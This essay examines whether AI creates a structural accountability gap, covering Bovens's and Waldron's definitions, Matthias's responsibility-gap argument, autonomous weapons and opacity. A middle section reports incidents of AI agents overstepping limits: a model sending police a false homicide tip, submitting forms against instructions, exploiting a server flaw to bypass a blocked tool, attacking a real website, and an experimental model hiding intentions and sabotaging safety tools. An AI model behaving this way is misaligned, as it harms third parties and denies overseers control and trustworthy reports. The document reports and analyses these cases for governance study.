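# The claim that AI creates an accountability gap: what it asserts, the reasons given for it, and whether the gap is structural

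## What the claim says and what accountability requires

An "accountability gap" in AI means that an AI system does harm and nobody effectively answers for it. The worry dates back at least to 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because people can neither control nor predict what such machines will do. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues used "accountability gap" in the title of a 2020 proposal for internal audits to mean a gap that companies can close, while other writers use the phrase for one that nobody can. Usage varies partly because the word "accountability" is itself unsettled. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, observed that hardly any two commentators on AI use it in the same sense.

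Asking who owes whom an account in a specific case helps to keep the senses apart. Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank has bought a scoring model from a software company, which trained it on repayment records from a data broker. The model gives her a score below the bank's cut-off, and the bank's system sends a refusal within seconds. No employee reads the application. She has a steady income and no debts, and she thinks the refusal is a mistake or something worse. Because of it, she loses the flat she was about to buy.

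Several answers are plausible at once. The bank arguably owes an account to her and another to the financial regulator. The software company owes the bank an account of how its model performs, and the manager who chose the cut-off owes an account to the bank's directors. The data broker has a contract with the software company but not with her, so it may think it owes her nothing.

### The parts of accountability

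Many writers on AI start from a definition of accountability that comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether European Union bodies answered to anyone. His definition involves two parties, which he calls the actor and the forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation of what it did and a justification for it. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, which may bring consequences for the actor. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or a journalist. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies the definition to machine learning and also counts the people harmed and those who speak for them as forums.

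Any of these parts can be missing on its own. A letter that says only "score too low" gives the applicant information but no justification. If the letter gives full reasons but no address for a reply, she can't question them. If a complaints desk listens to her but can neither change the decision nor pass the case to someone who can, the consequences are missing. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, whether or not they follow, separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not be fines. An ombudsman without formal powers can still obtain redress, and bad publicity can end a career.

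Publishing the model's code would not be enough either. A forum can use what is published, but Bovens does not count transparency as accountability, because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine the material. Consulting borrowers before the launch would also fall outside the definition, because accountability concerns past conduct, even though the prospect of being held accountable may change conduct beforehand.

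The bank might deny that it owes her an explanation. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, points out that Bovens described practices in which actor and forum already agree that an explanation is due. Under a strict reading of his definition, an actor could escape accountability by not believing that it owed one. Johnson instead treats accountability as a social practice that takes time to form. When a citizens' group demands to know what a factory puts in the water and the company refuses, the demand may be an early step towards a norm or a law. On this view, accountability for algorithms is still forming, which leaves open whether a present gap is permanent or could close as the practice develops.

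Later definitions mostly add standards, which Bovens left implicit. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, ask who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, why and by what mechanism. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, also lists standards beside the actor and the forum. Standards matter for AI because a regulator may have the bank's full explanation and still have no agreed test for whether the model was good enough.

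### Answering for a wrong, and answering to whoever gave you the job

Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, distinguishes forensic accountability from agent accountability. In forensic accountability, a tribunal, which need not be a court in the strict sense, assesses someone's actions by an existing standard. In agent accountability, a person who has taken on a delegated task owes the delegator an account of it. (An "agent" here is anyone who acts for another, such as an estate agent or a lawyer, and not a piece of software.) The delegator chooses the basis of assessment and may ask for an account without suspecting anything wrong.

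The loan applicant has delegated nothing to the bank, so her complaint is a matter of forensic accountability. She needs an external standard, such as a law against discrimination in lending, and someone to apply it. The software company's duty to the bank and the manager's duty to the directors are both matters of agent accountability. One kind of accountability can work well while the other fails. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which political scientists have found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, the lending bank's directors might receive a thorough report on the model every quarter while the applicant receives nothing.

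The distinction also determines who must make the account clear. Waldron holds that an agent must, if humanly possible, give the account in a form the delegator can follow, rather than leave the delegator to piece it together. A software company that merely tells the bank its model is complicated has therefore failed in a duty. The applicant has no such claim on the bank unless a law gives her one. The EU's data protection regulation partly does this. Johnson notes that it gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

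Waldron and Bovens disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Waldron holds that an agent owes an account even when no sanction is in prospect, whereas Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition of accountability. The difference is slight between a delegator and an agent, because the delegator can usually dismiss the agent. Someone outside the relationship cannot, and the possibility of consequences is the main reason for her to demand an account, so it belongs in the definition.

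### Moral responsibility and liability

Moral responsibility connects a person to an act or outcome in a way that makes praise or blame fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most analyses share. The person must be causally connected to the outcome, usually with some control over it; must be able to know and consider the possible consequences; and must be free to act. The manager who approved the scoring model may not meet the knowledge condition. If her tests showed no fault, and no reasonable person would have looked further, blaming her is unfair.

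She can still answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes answerability from blameworthiness: others can intelligibly ask her for her reasons, and blame comes into question only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. An excuse therefore counts as a successful account. Once she has explained what she tested and what she missed, and the forum has decided whether to accept her explanation, she has been held to account even if nobody is guilty.

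Philosophers disagree about whether a responsibility gap is automatically an accountability gap. On one view, which Lechterman reports, a person must be responsible for something to be accountable for it. Matthias's argument would then establish both gaps, because a harm for which nobody is responsible would also be one for which nobody is accountable. Nissenbaum held that being responsible for something is enough to make a person accountable for it but isn't necessary, since people also answer for their subordinates, pets and machines. Her view fits the way institutions work, and this report uses "accountability" in her sense from here on.

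The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders propose, more radically, holding the software itself accountable, though not responsible, because people can correct it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting a bank's scoring model is a consequence of a kind, but it gives the applicant no justification, and someone at the bank has to decide to do it.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. A person can be liable without being morally at fault, and under strict liability the injured party need not even prove carelessness. Cooper and colleagues observe that a society may designate someone as accountable or liable because they have money, can explain what happened, or hold a senior position, even if they did not directly cause the harm. Courts often deal with liability and accountability together, but one can exist without the other. If the bank's insurer pays the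 applicant and the bank says nothing, she is compensated but still does not know why the model refused her. An ombudsman might obtain a full explanation but have no power to order payment.

### Two conditions and five sources of failure

Lechterman sets two conditions for accountability. The parties must have some basic agreement on who owes an account to whom, for what and by which standards, and whoever owes the account must be able to give it. An accountability gap is a systemic problem with either condition. A lending industry that cannot explain why it refuses loans has such a gap, but a clerk losing one file is an isolated failure.

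Lechterman traces the gap to agency spread across people and machines, to opacity, and to moral and regulatory disagreement. Taken more finely, these make the five sources that writers on AI usually offer:

- Loss of human control: the people who built and used the system neither chose nor foresaw its output, so they lack reasons of their own to give for it. This attacks the ability to give an account.
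- Opacity: those who need an account cannot find out or understand how the system reached its result, and sometimes its makers cannot either. Ability fails here too.
- Many contributors: so many people and firms took part that they dispute who owes the account, and each knows only its own share. Both agreement and ability suffer.
- Immature standards: no settled test exists for whether the work was good enough, so the parties lack agreement on the standard.
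- Ethical disagreement: people differ over what AI ought to do in the first place, which undermines agreement at a deeper level than a missing technical test.

The last of these can be a problem even for a well-run lender. Lechterman imagines a credit-rating algorithm whose designers want to widen access to credit, limit arbitrary decisions by loan officers and reduce defaults. It may achieve all three and still treat certain people unfairly. The bank will defend its intentions and results while the applicant objects to how it treated her, and both may be sincere.

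Neither condition covers consequences, which makes one case awkward. The bank might admit that it owes the applicant an explanation and have one ready, but decline to give it. This is also a gap on Lechterman's account, which includes cases where parties agree on the terms but systematically fail to uphold them. But the failure is one of enforcement, and none of the five sources obviously explains it.

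### Four kinds of gap in one refusal

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem differently, into four gaps according to the kind of responsibility that is missing. Three apply directly to the loan case. The fourth, the gap in public accountability, would apply if the lender were public instead of a private bank.

| Gap | What goes missing | In the loan case |
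|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Fair blame for wrongdoing, which rests on intention, knowledge or control | The refusal was wrong, but the bank and the software company each have a legitimate excuse: nobody meant it or could reasonably have foreseen it |
| Moral accountability | People's capacity to explain their reasons and actions to one another | The applicant telephones, and the loan officer sees only a score and cannot tell her why it was low |
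| Public accountability | Public agents' explanation of their actions to a public forum | A state lending agency uses the model, and the private contractor that built it will not disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and motivation to prevent harm beforehand | The engineers watch speed and default rates, and it occurs to none of them to check who gets refused |

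One of these gaps can exist without the others. If the bank used a simple points formula instead of a learned model, the loan officer could explain every refusal. But if nobody had foreseen that the formula would exclude people who had recently moved to the country, the culpability gap would remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that these gaps don't require a machine that learns. Bureaucracies and corporations produced them before AI did, through complicated chains of people, and learning systems add opacity and unpredictability.

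The culpability gap is the responsibility gap in the narrow philosophical sense. Moral and public accountability are closer to the relation Bovens described, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci include under moral accountability ordinary why-questions between friends and colleagues, where no sanction is at stake. The active responsibility gap arises before anyone gives an account. It consists largely of people not seeing what they ought to do or not doing it, so it would largely disappear if they did.

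### Three readings of "nobody answers", and a test

The sentence "nobody answers for it" can mean that nobody ought to answer for it, which is the reading closest to Matthias. On this reading, the bank, the software company and the broker all took reasonable care and have an excuse, and it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible for the harm. The dispute is about what fairness requires, so finding more documents would not settle it unless they showed that somebody knew more, or could have done more, than it seemed.

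An accountability gap can also mean that somebody ought to answer but the forum cannot find out who. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, run on the open-source system OpenClaw, that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. It used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. For cases like this, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls for ways to hold accountable an agent or its owner, "if one can be found", and describes the lack of such ways as an accountability gap.

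An accountability gap can also arise when everybody knows who ought to answer but no forum can make them. The applicant knows which bank refused her, but that does not help her if the bank pleads trade secrecy and no law overrides the plea. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's reporting on US welfare systems, in which private contractors were unable or unwilling to disclose why their software had failed. Cooper and colleagues describe an older version of this gap, in which software firms keep ownership of their products but disclaim responsibility for them through terms of service.

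The readings need different evidence and different remedies. Failing to trace an operator doesn't show that nobody ought to answer, since the complaint makes sense only if the operator owes something. If a firm uses its contracts to avoid answering, it may still be possible to find what caused the harm. Registers and logs help to find people, and laws help to compel them to answer, but neither would make it fair to blame someone who had a good excuse.

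In the rest of this report, a gap is structural if it would remain even if every party did its duty, kept good records and faced working institutions. In the loan case, suppose that the bank checked the model on past applicants and stored the inputs, the score and the model version, that the software company documented its training data, and that a court could question both firms and order a remedy. If someone would then be both obliged and able to answer the applicant's question, the original gap was a shortfall, however common such shortfalls are. If nobody could give the account even then, or nobody could properly owe it, the gap is structural.

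In this test, "working institutions" means courts and regulators with ordinary powers to demand records, ask questions and impose consequences. If the term required them always to find someone to answer, no gap could ever be structural. "Did its duty" assumes that people know what the duty was. If the duty itself is disputed, as with ethical disagreement, the test gives no clear result until somebody settles which standard applies, at least for the purpose of the case.

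The test is stricter than the closest concept in recent work, which Nguyen and colleagues call constitutive unaccountability. They argue that some arrangements of actors, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". But they mean effort within the existing arrangement, and they allow that changing it may make accountability possible. One of their 20 conditions is that practitioners lack contact with the standards that apply to their work. Under the test above, this is a shortfall, because doing one's duty includes learning the standards.

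Existing accounts differ on whether the problem of many contributors can be solved. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through pre-trained components as an addressable technical challenge. Lechterman agrees that better record-keeping would help where participants merely failed to note what they did, but thinks some causal chains are too long or convoluted for anyone to separate the contributions in practice. If such chains exist and no single organisation can properly answer for the whole, they are candidates for a structural gap.

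## Loss of human control as a source of the gap

A machine that learns may do things that its makers did not program and its users did not request, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias developed this idea into the argument that later writers still criticize or try to fix.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. When a machine works as its manufacturer specified, its operator is responsible for what it does. When it departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual marks the boundary, because the operator can learn from it how the machine will behave, and this puts her in control. Even a candle has an implicit manual. A man who burns his house down with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the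 candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, since candles are not supposed to explode.

No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a lot of money. The operator gave no bad command, and the manufacturer can point out that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery. Even a mathematical proof that the lift's average waiting times will eventually reach the best possible value would not rule out a wait like this one.

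In steps, the argument runs:

1. Holding a person responsible for an outcome is fair only if she had enough control over her behaviour and its consequences.
2. She has that control only if she knows the relevant facts, including how the machine will behave, and can choose between alternatives in the light of them.
3. With some learning machines, neither the maker nor the operator can predict, even in principle, how the machine will behave.
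4. So neither of them has enough control over what it does.
5. So holding either of them responsible for it is unfair.

Most of Matthias's paper defends the claim about prediction. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, so an engineer can test it but cannot inspect it to see what it has or hasn't learned. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make errors to improve, and its maker has to allow them. A software agent operates out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear of a fault only much later. Human supervision does not help where the machine is too fast for the supervisor or has better information. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. A senior pathologist who checked every result could take responsibility for it, but the program would be unnecessary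 if one were available.

Matthias thought society must then either stop using such machines or face a responsibility gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge. He thought giving up the machines was unrealistic, because planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs that people can verify. He did not call the gap permanent, though, and ended by asking for a way to address it in "moral practice and legislation". The gap he describes would remain even if everyone did their duty, since the lift's maker made no mistake. But it depends on the rules for assigning responsibility that he started from, which people can change.

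The argument also supports less than Matthias claims. He says he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility together, but premises about fair blame do not settle who should pay, and strict liability exists to make people pay without proof of fault. The conclusion concerns only makers and operators. Matthias says that the errors of such machines must be attributed to the machine itself, but he does not consider whether a machine could bear responsibility for them.

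### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow looks for someone to hold responsible in the pilot's place and rules out each candidate.

The programmer may have warned the military that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case those who chose to use it accepted the risk. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its programming determines what it does, so blaming the programmer would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

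The commanding officer is the more natural choice, because officers already answer for weapons that miss. But if the aircraft picks its own targets, the order to launch it does not determine whom it kills, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the officer responsible for a choice she didn't make. The remaining candidate is the machine itself, but Sparrow holds that nothing can be responsible unless it can be punished, and the aircraft can't be punished because it can't suffer.

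Sparrow also holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He therefore concludes that using such weapons is unethical, whereas Matthias had dismissed giving up the technology as unrealistic. Their positions are closer than this suggests, because an army can do without a particular weapon more easily than a remote clinic can do without its only means of diagnosis.

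The step about the officer is the doubtful one. An artillery officer doesn't determine where each shell lands either, but few people would accept that as an excuse for shelling a village. Sparrow's argument requires a moral difference between a shell that scatters and a machine that selects its targets. For the officer, both are sources of error, and she may know how often the errors happen but not when each one will. If she can be blamed for what the shells hit, it can't be because she foresaw where each one would land.

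### Foreseeing an act and foreseeing a kind of harm

Much everyday blame works the same way. Someone who leaves a dog with a history of biting unattended in a playground does not know whether it will bite, or which child, or when. But knowing the kind of harm to expect is enough to make her blameworthy.

The usual view of moral responsibility treats control and knowledge as separate conditions, as does a 2023 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). Matthias makes prediction part of control. The problem looks less serious when the two conditions are kept separate. The lift's manufacturer controlled the design and the sale, and the building's owner controlled the installation. Neither knew in advance about the half-hour on the 34th floor, but it is far from obvious that they needed to know about it to be responsible.

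Unpredictability can even add to people's duties. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies (2025)*, a handbook chapter that denies the responsibility gap, points out that developers of autonomous systems often cannot predict what the system will decide, and infers that they must think harder than other engineers about what might go wrong. Someone who neglects a duty that comes with their role may deserve blame. On this view, developers can use "nobody could have known what it would do" as an excuse only if they took that extra care beforehand.

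It is hard to say how broadly to define the kind of harm a maker must foresee. Everyone foresees that software sometimes causes harm. If that were enough, every maker would be responsible for any harm their software caused, and the knowledge condition would rule nothing out. A reasonable limit is that the harm must be described specifically enough for a careful person to know what to do differently. A maker who foresees that a lift may strand people on a busy day can add a rule that sends a lift to any floor where someone has waited five minutes, whereas one who foresees only that something may go wrong has no way to act on it except by not building the lift.

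Matthias anticipated some of this. He grants in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not properly warn of the dangers, but calls that a different point. In another note he considers statistical prediction, and replies that knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee against errors, and so does not help with responsibility. He is right that the figure can't be used to predict what a lift will do at a given time, but it is what a buyer needs to decide whether to install one. If installing the lift was careless given that figure, the owner's carelessness is part of why the executive missed his meeting.

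Matthias's best answer is to accept all this and point to the careful deployer. According to a post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, a centre for practical ethics, deciding to risk a bad outcome may not be enough for genuine moral responsibility if the decision was justified and neither negligent nor reckless. This is plausible in surgery, where a surgeon who performs a necessary operation with a 2% risk of death foresees the kind of harm that may follow. If the patient dies although she did everything well, blaming her would be wrong. So foreseeing the kind of harm makes people responsible only when the risk was unjustified, and Matthias's conclusion still holds for those who took a justified risk and were unlucky.

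Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines a fully automated car factory that needs a person only to press the start button. If the factory builds the car in the blueprint, she is responsible for the product. But suppose the robots find a part missing and, instead of halting, redesign the car around a makeshift component. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they were running a program that allowed them to adapt from the beginning. He still thinks that holding the person at the button wholly responsible may be too much, because she could neither foresee nor control the change. The example is hard mainly because it focuses on her, even though someone built the robots to improvise when a part is missing and a factory owner could have insisted that they stop.

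### Control over deployment, and the control gap

The argument for a gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. Johannes Himmelreich rejects this assumption in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that the commander decides whether the weapon goes into action, which is a form of control over what follows. He offers this as a step towards a more general view, that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. History gives the idea some support, since officers have never controlled every shot their soldiers fire.

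Still, deciding whether to deploy a weapon gives a commander only coarse control. Suppose the weapon behaves lawfully on 999 of 1,000 missions, and she has good reason to use it. Her order makes an atrocity possible but not likely, and she cannot order only the lawful missions. Himmelreich's reply shows that she can meet the control condition, but whether she is to blame for the unlawful mission also depends on what she knew and whether the risk was worth taking. A commander who had been told of the error rate and sent the weapon into a crowded town would be more to blame than one who sent it over open sea.

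Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) and deny that there are responsibility gaps at all. They argue that some harms done by autonomous machines are blameless, so no blame is missing in those cases. Where blame is appropriate, they say, it is indirect and falls on designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the real problem is a "control gap" in machines that expose people to more than a morally acceptable level of risk. Such a machine causes things to happen without the kind of control it ought to imitate, that of an agent who responds properly to reasons.

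Treating the problem as a control gap changes the remedy. Appointing someone in advance to take the blame could address a shortage of people to blame, but a control gap requires making the machine safer or not using it. The problem may seem structural, but engineers and regulators could in principle solve it, provided that someone can say what level of risk is acceptable.

Matthias can agree with part of this, because he already accepts that some accidents are blameless. He says that when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He can add that learning machines change how many wrongs are nobody's fault, and which kinds. An error in conventional software was always somebody's error, but some errors are part of the normal operation of machines that learn in use. If machines take over diagnosis or the choice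 of targets, then wrong diagnoses and wrongful killings, for which people are used to finding someone to blame, will more often be nobody's fault. That could happen even if the total number of such wrongs fell.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could accept this and still say that nothing is missing. The disagreement is then less about the facts than about whether having fewer people to blame is itself bad, and Peter Königs has questioned what exactly the problem would be. That question matters less for accountability. The surgeon whose patient dies can explain why she operated, what she knew and what she did, and a hospital inquiry can judge her answer. A careful deployer who took a justified risk can also explain the decision and have it judged.

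### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department's website for unsolved murders. The tip presented the sender as someone who might have information about a case, but the model had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model was taking part in an automated test in which its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out.

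The details come from Anthropic's own report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions barred the model from logging in or opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details, or sending anything destructive, but they did not bar it from submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description of the perpetrator. It left the name and contact fields empty.

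Viewed as a single act, this closely fits Matthias's argument. No person chose the police site, thought of sending a tip or wrote the message. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted on the morning of 18 July that a false witness statement would reach Philadelphia by midnight.

This kind of act was foreseeable. An agent with access to live websites, told to invent tasks and perform them, will sooner or later type invented content into a form and send it. In 2024, when Anthropic released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it described systems for steering the model away from posting on social media, registering web domains and interacting with government websites. Those safeguards were for a public product and may not have applied to this test, but they show that the company knew of this kind of risk. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes earlier tests in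 which Claude models tried to contact the police. That is weaker evidence, because those models were reacting to requests that might be illegal, whereas Haiku 4.5 was filling in a form.

The description "may send made-up content through a real form" is also specific enough to act on. Anthropic could have forbidden form submissions, used offline copies of the pages or checked each submission before it went out. It has since taken similar steps, shutting down the testing process and adding a validation step for future tests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). So the people who set up the test could control whether the model was able to send a message, though not what the message said. Their failure to take such precautions looks like an ordinary oversight, and a fairly minor one given the consequences.

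The account came late.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police, by the police's account | 81 |
| 8 October | The two sides meet | 82 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) also gives 7 October as the date of notification, but according to a note in Anthropic's report, the company shared the finding on 8 October, after completing its technical review. The one-day difference hardly matters compared with the 72 days before Anthropic noticed anything. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

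Most parts of accountability were eventually in place. Anthropic explained itself to the department and then to the public, and the department passed judgement. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use (2026)*, Anthropic says it also briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency concerned. The consequences were lighter, consisting of public criticism and measures Anthropic chose for itself, including switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

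The police could not have discovered this on their own. They did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and when they searched their records, they found it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The false tip was also anonymous, so it did not identify the company whose software wrote it. The account depended on Anthropic searching its own logs and deciding to disclose what it found. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who was encouraged by the voluntary disclosure but thought it underscored the need for independent verification.

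That weakness is unrelated to whether anyone could predict the model's behaviour. Matthias said that an agent's maker might learn of a fault only much later, and the 72 days are consistent with this, but the logs existed throughout and better monitoring would have found the tip sooner. Anthropic says it has since built tools that blocked all the cases it described when it tested them. This is encouraging, though tools built after those incidents would be expected to block them.

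The same disclosures include a harder case. According to Fortune, Anthropic also reported that a model had submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. Here the designers seem to have set the limit they forgot to set in the Philadelphia test, and the model violated it. If the instruction was clear and the checks were as good as anyone knew how to make them, blame becomes much harder to place, although the agency that runs the website would still know whom to ask about what happened. The careful deployer in Matthias's argument then starts to seem like someone who could really exist.

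### How far today's agents strengthen the premise

Matthias's lift is a poor model for an AI agent in 2026 because the two are unpredictable for different reasons. The lift kept changing its own parameters in use, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. In that respect, the model is less like the machines that worried him most. It is unpredictable because people give it a wide range of tasks and let it act in many settings. Matthias's remark that the programmer hands part of her control to the environment therefore fits today's agents better than it fit the lift he described in 2004, which operated in a much simpler environment.

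Agents also pursue goals by methods that nobody specified. After two days with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* that it knew a great many tricks and would use almost any of them to reach its goal. One developer's impression is weak evidence, but Anthropic has disclosed similar behaviour. In a case that Bot Mutiny summarises, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's website that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the server that returned any file requested, used the script to copy the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. The person who wanted the analysis would have had no reason to expect any of these steps.

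Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The path through the university's server was a surprise, but any developer should now expect that an agent blocked from its goal may look for a way round the block. In the cybersecurity tests of 2026, Anthropic told models that they were in a simulation, but they had been connected to the internet by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic later altered the record of another incident to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. Developers can test in advance for behaviour that recurs like this. Anthropic thinks such behaviour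 is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That could still mean up to a hundred cases in a million responses, and no one can predict which responses they will be. Matthias would compare this to his example of the 97% of lifts. But a company that knows this rate and how many responses its model gives can't claim to be surprised when a case occurs.

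The premise is strongest for kinds of harm that nobody has yet seen. In November 2025 Anthropic published a paper about an experimental model trained on real coding environments. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. A few years earlier, a developer whose model did this might fairly have said that no reasonable person would have looked for it. Anthropic later published case studies of agents that alter records or hide changes to code, with the stated purpose of letting others measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. Each such disclosure makes it harder for later developers to use that defence. But it doesn't help the people whom a new kind of failure harms first, and more capable agents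 may well produce new kinds faster than researchers can describe them.

Supervision has become harder in a way that favours Matthias. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she gains nothing by delegating. If she reviews patterns at the end of the week, she may discover that the agent has leaked confidential results when it is too late to stop it. The paper argues that overseeing an agent by reacting to what it does has reached structural limits here. People must instead exercise much of their control before the agent starts, by setting its rules, its values and the situations in which it must stop and ask. Afterwards they inspect what it did and revise the rules. This is a philosophical proposal, not a tested method, and the paper discusses the risk that such control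 is an illusion. Philadelphia shows one way it can fail, since Anthropic wrote rules in advance but did not include forms in them.

The paper's view of responsibility is useful even if its method disappoints. Because the research leader had the chance to take precautions, others may ask her to justify herself whether or not she was at fault. Control over the agent's setup is enough for that, and the people who deploy today's agents have it. Controlling only the setup limits what she can explain, though. She can say why she gave the agent access to her mail and which rules she wrote, but the correspondent whose secret got out may want to know why the agent sent that message. Anthropic had the same problem with the tip. It could say exactly what it had told the model to do and what it had failed to forbid. But when asked why Haiku 4.5 invented a witness, it could say only that the model "appears"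 to have been producing example content, and that this view might change with further analysis.

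## Opacity as an obstacle to giving an account

The argument from opacity starts from cases like the false tip, where even Anthropic could only guess why its model had acted as it did. When a machine makes a decision, the reasons an account should give are somewhere in the machine, and people can't state them if they can't read it. The refused loan applicant can't tell whether she has grounds to object, the bank can defend the refusal only by pointing to the score, and a court that hears her complaint has no reasons to assess. Lechterman adds that if a system isn't accountable to its own designers and operators, it can't realistically be accountable to anyone else.

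The argument from opacity applies even when a system's behavior is predictable. A bank might predict exactly how many people its model will refuse next month and still be unable to explain why it refused a particular applicant.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and unreadable networks

*How the machine thinks*, an article on automated classification in areas such as credit scoring and fraud detection, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates. Calling a model a "black box" does not distinguish between them, although different people can remove each one and some are much harder to remove than others.

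The software company could end the secrecy at any time by handing over its model. It would lose some of its advantage over competitors, and applicants might learn to game the score. A court can limit both problems by showing the material only to an expert bound to confidentiality. Legislatures can also let courts order companies to disclose evidence, as the EU has done.

Overcoming a lack of expertise takes time and money. The applicant can't read code, and neither can most judges, so either the forum pays an expert to explain it or the law makes the bank explain itself in ordinary language. Disclosing the code alone isn't enough. Williams and colleagues cite the view that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, because experts can sometimes work out what a program does without its code, and the code may be too hard to analyse even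 when they have it.

Unreadable networks remain a problem even after full disclosure to the best experts. Matthias pointed out that engineers can't inspect a trained network to see what it has learned. One reason, according to *The Story So Far*, a plain-language history of attempts to read such networks, is that concepts can be spread over combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Tens of thousands of neurons can represent millions of concepts this way, far too many for people to map by hand.

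The bank can avoid this problem by using a simpler model. According to Williams and colleagues, the easiest models to interpret use few inputs and respond to each in a constant or at least consistent way. A simpler model may lose little accuracy when it scores loans from a dozen figures, but there may be no simple model that works for reading letters or medical scans. Making the network itself interpretable is a research problem, and nobody knows yet how much of it researchers can solve.

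### What Eric Loomis could not see

The best-known court case about secrecy is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in 2016. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe that rates a person's risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing them with a similar group. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to a total of six years of confinement and five of supervision.

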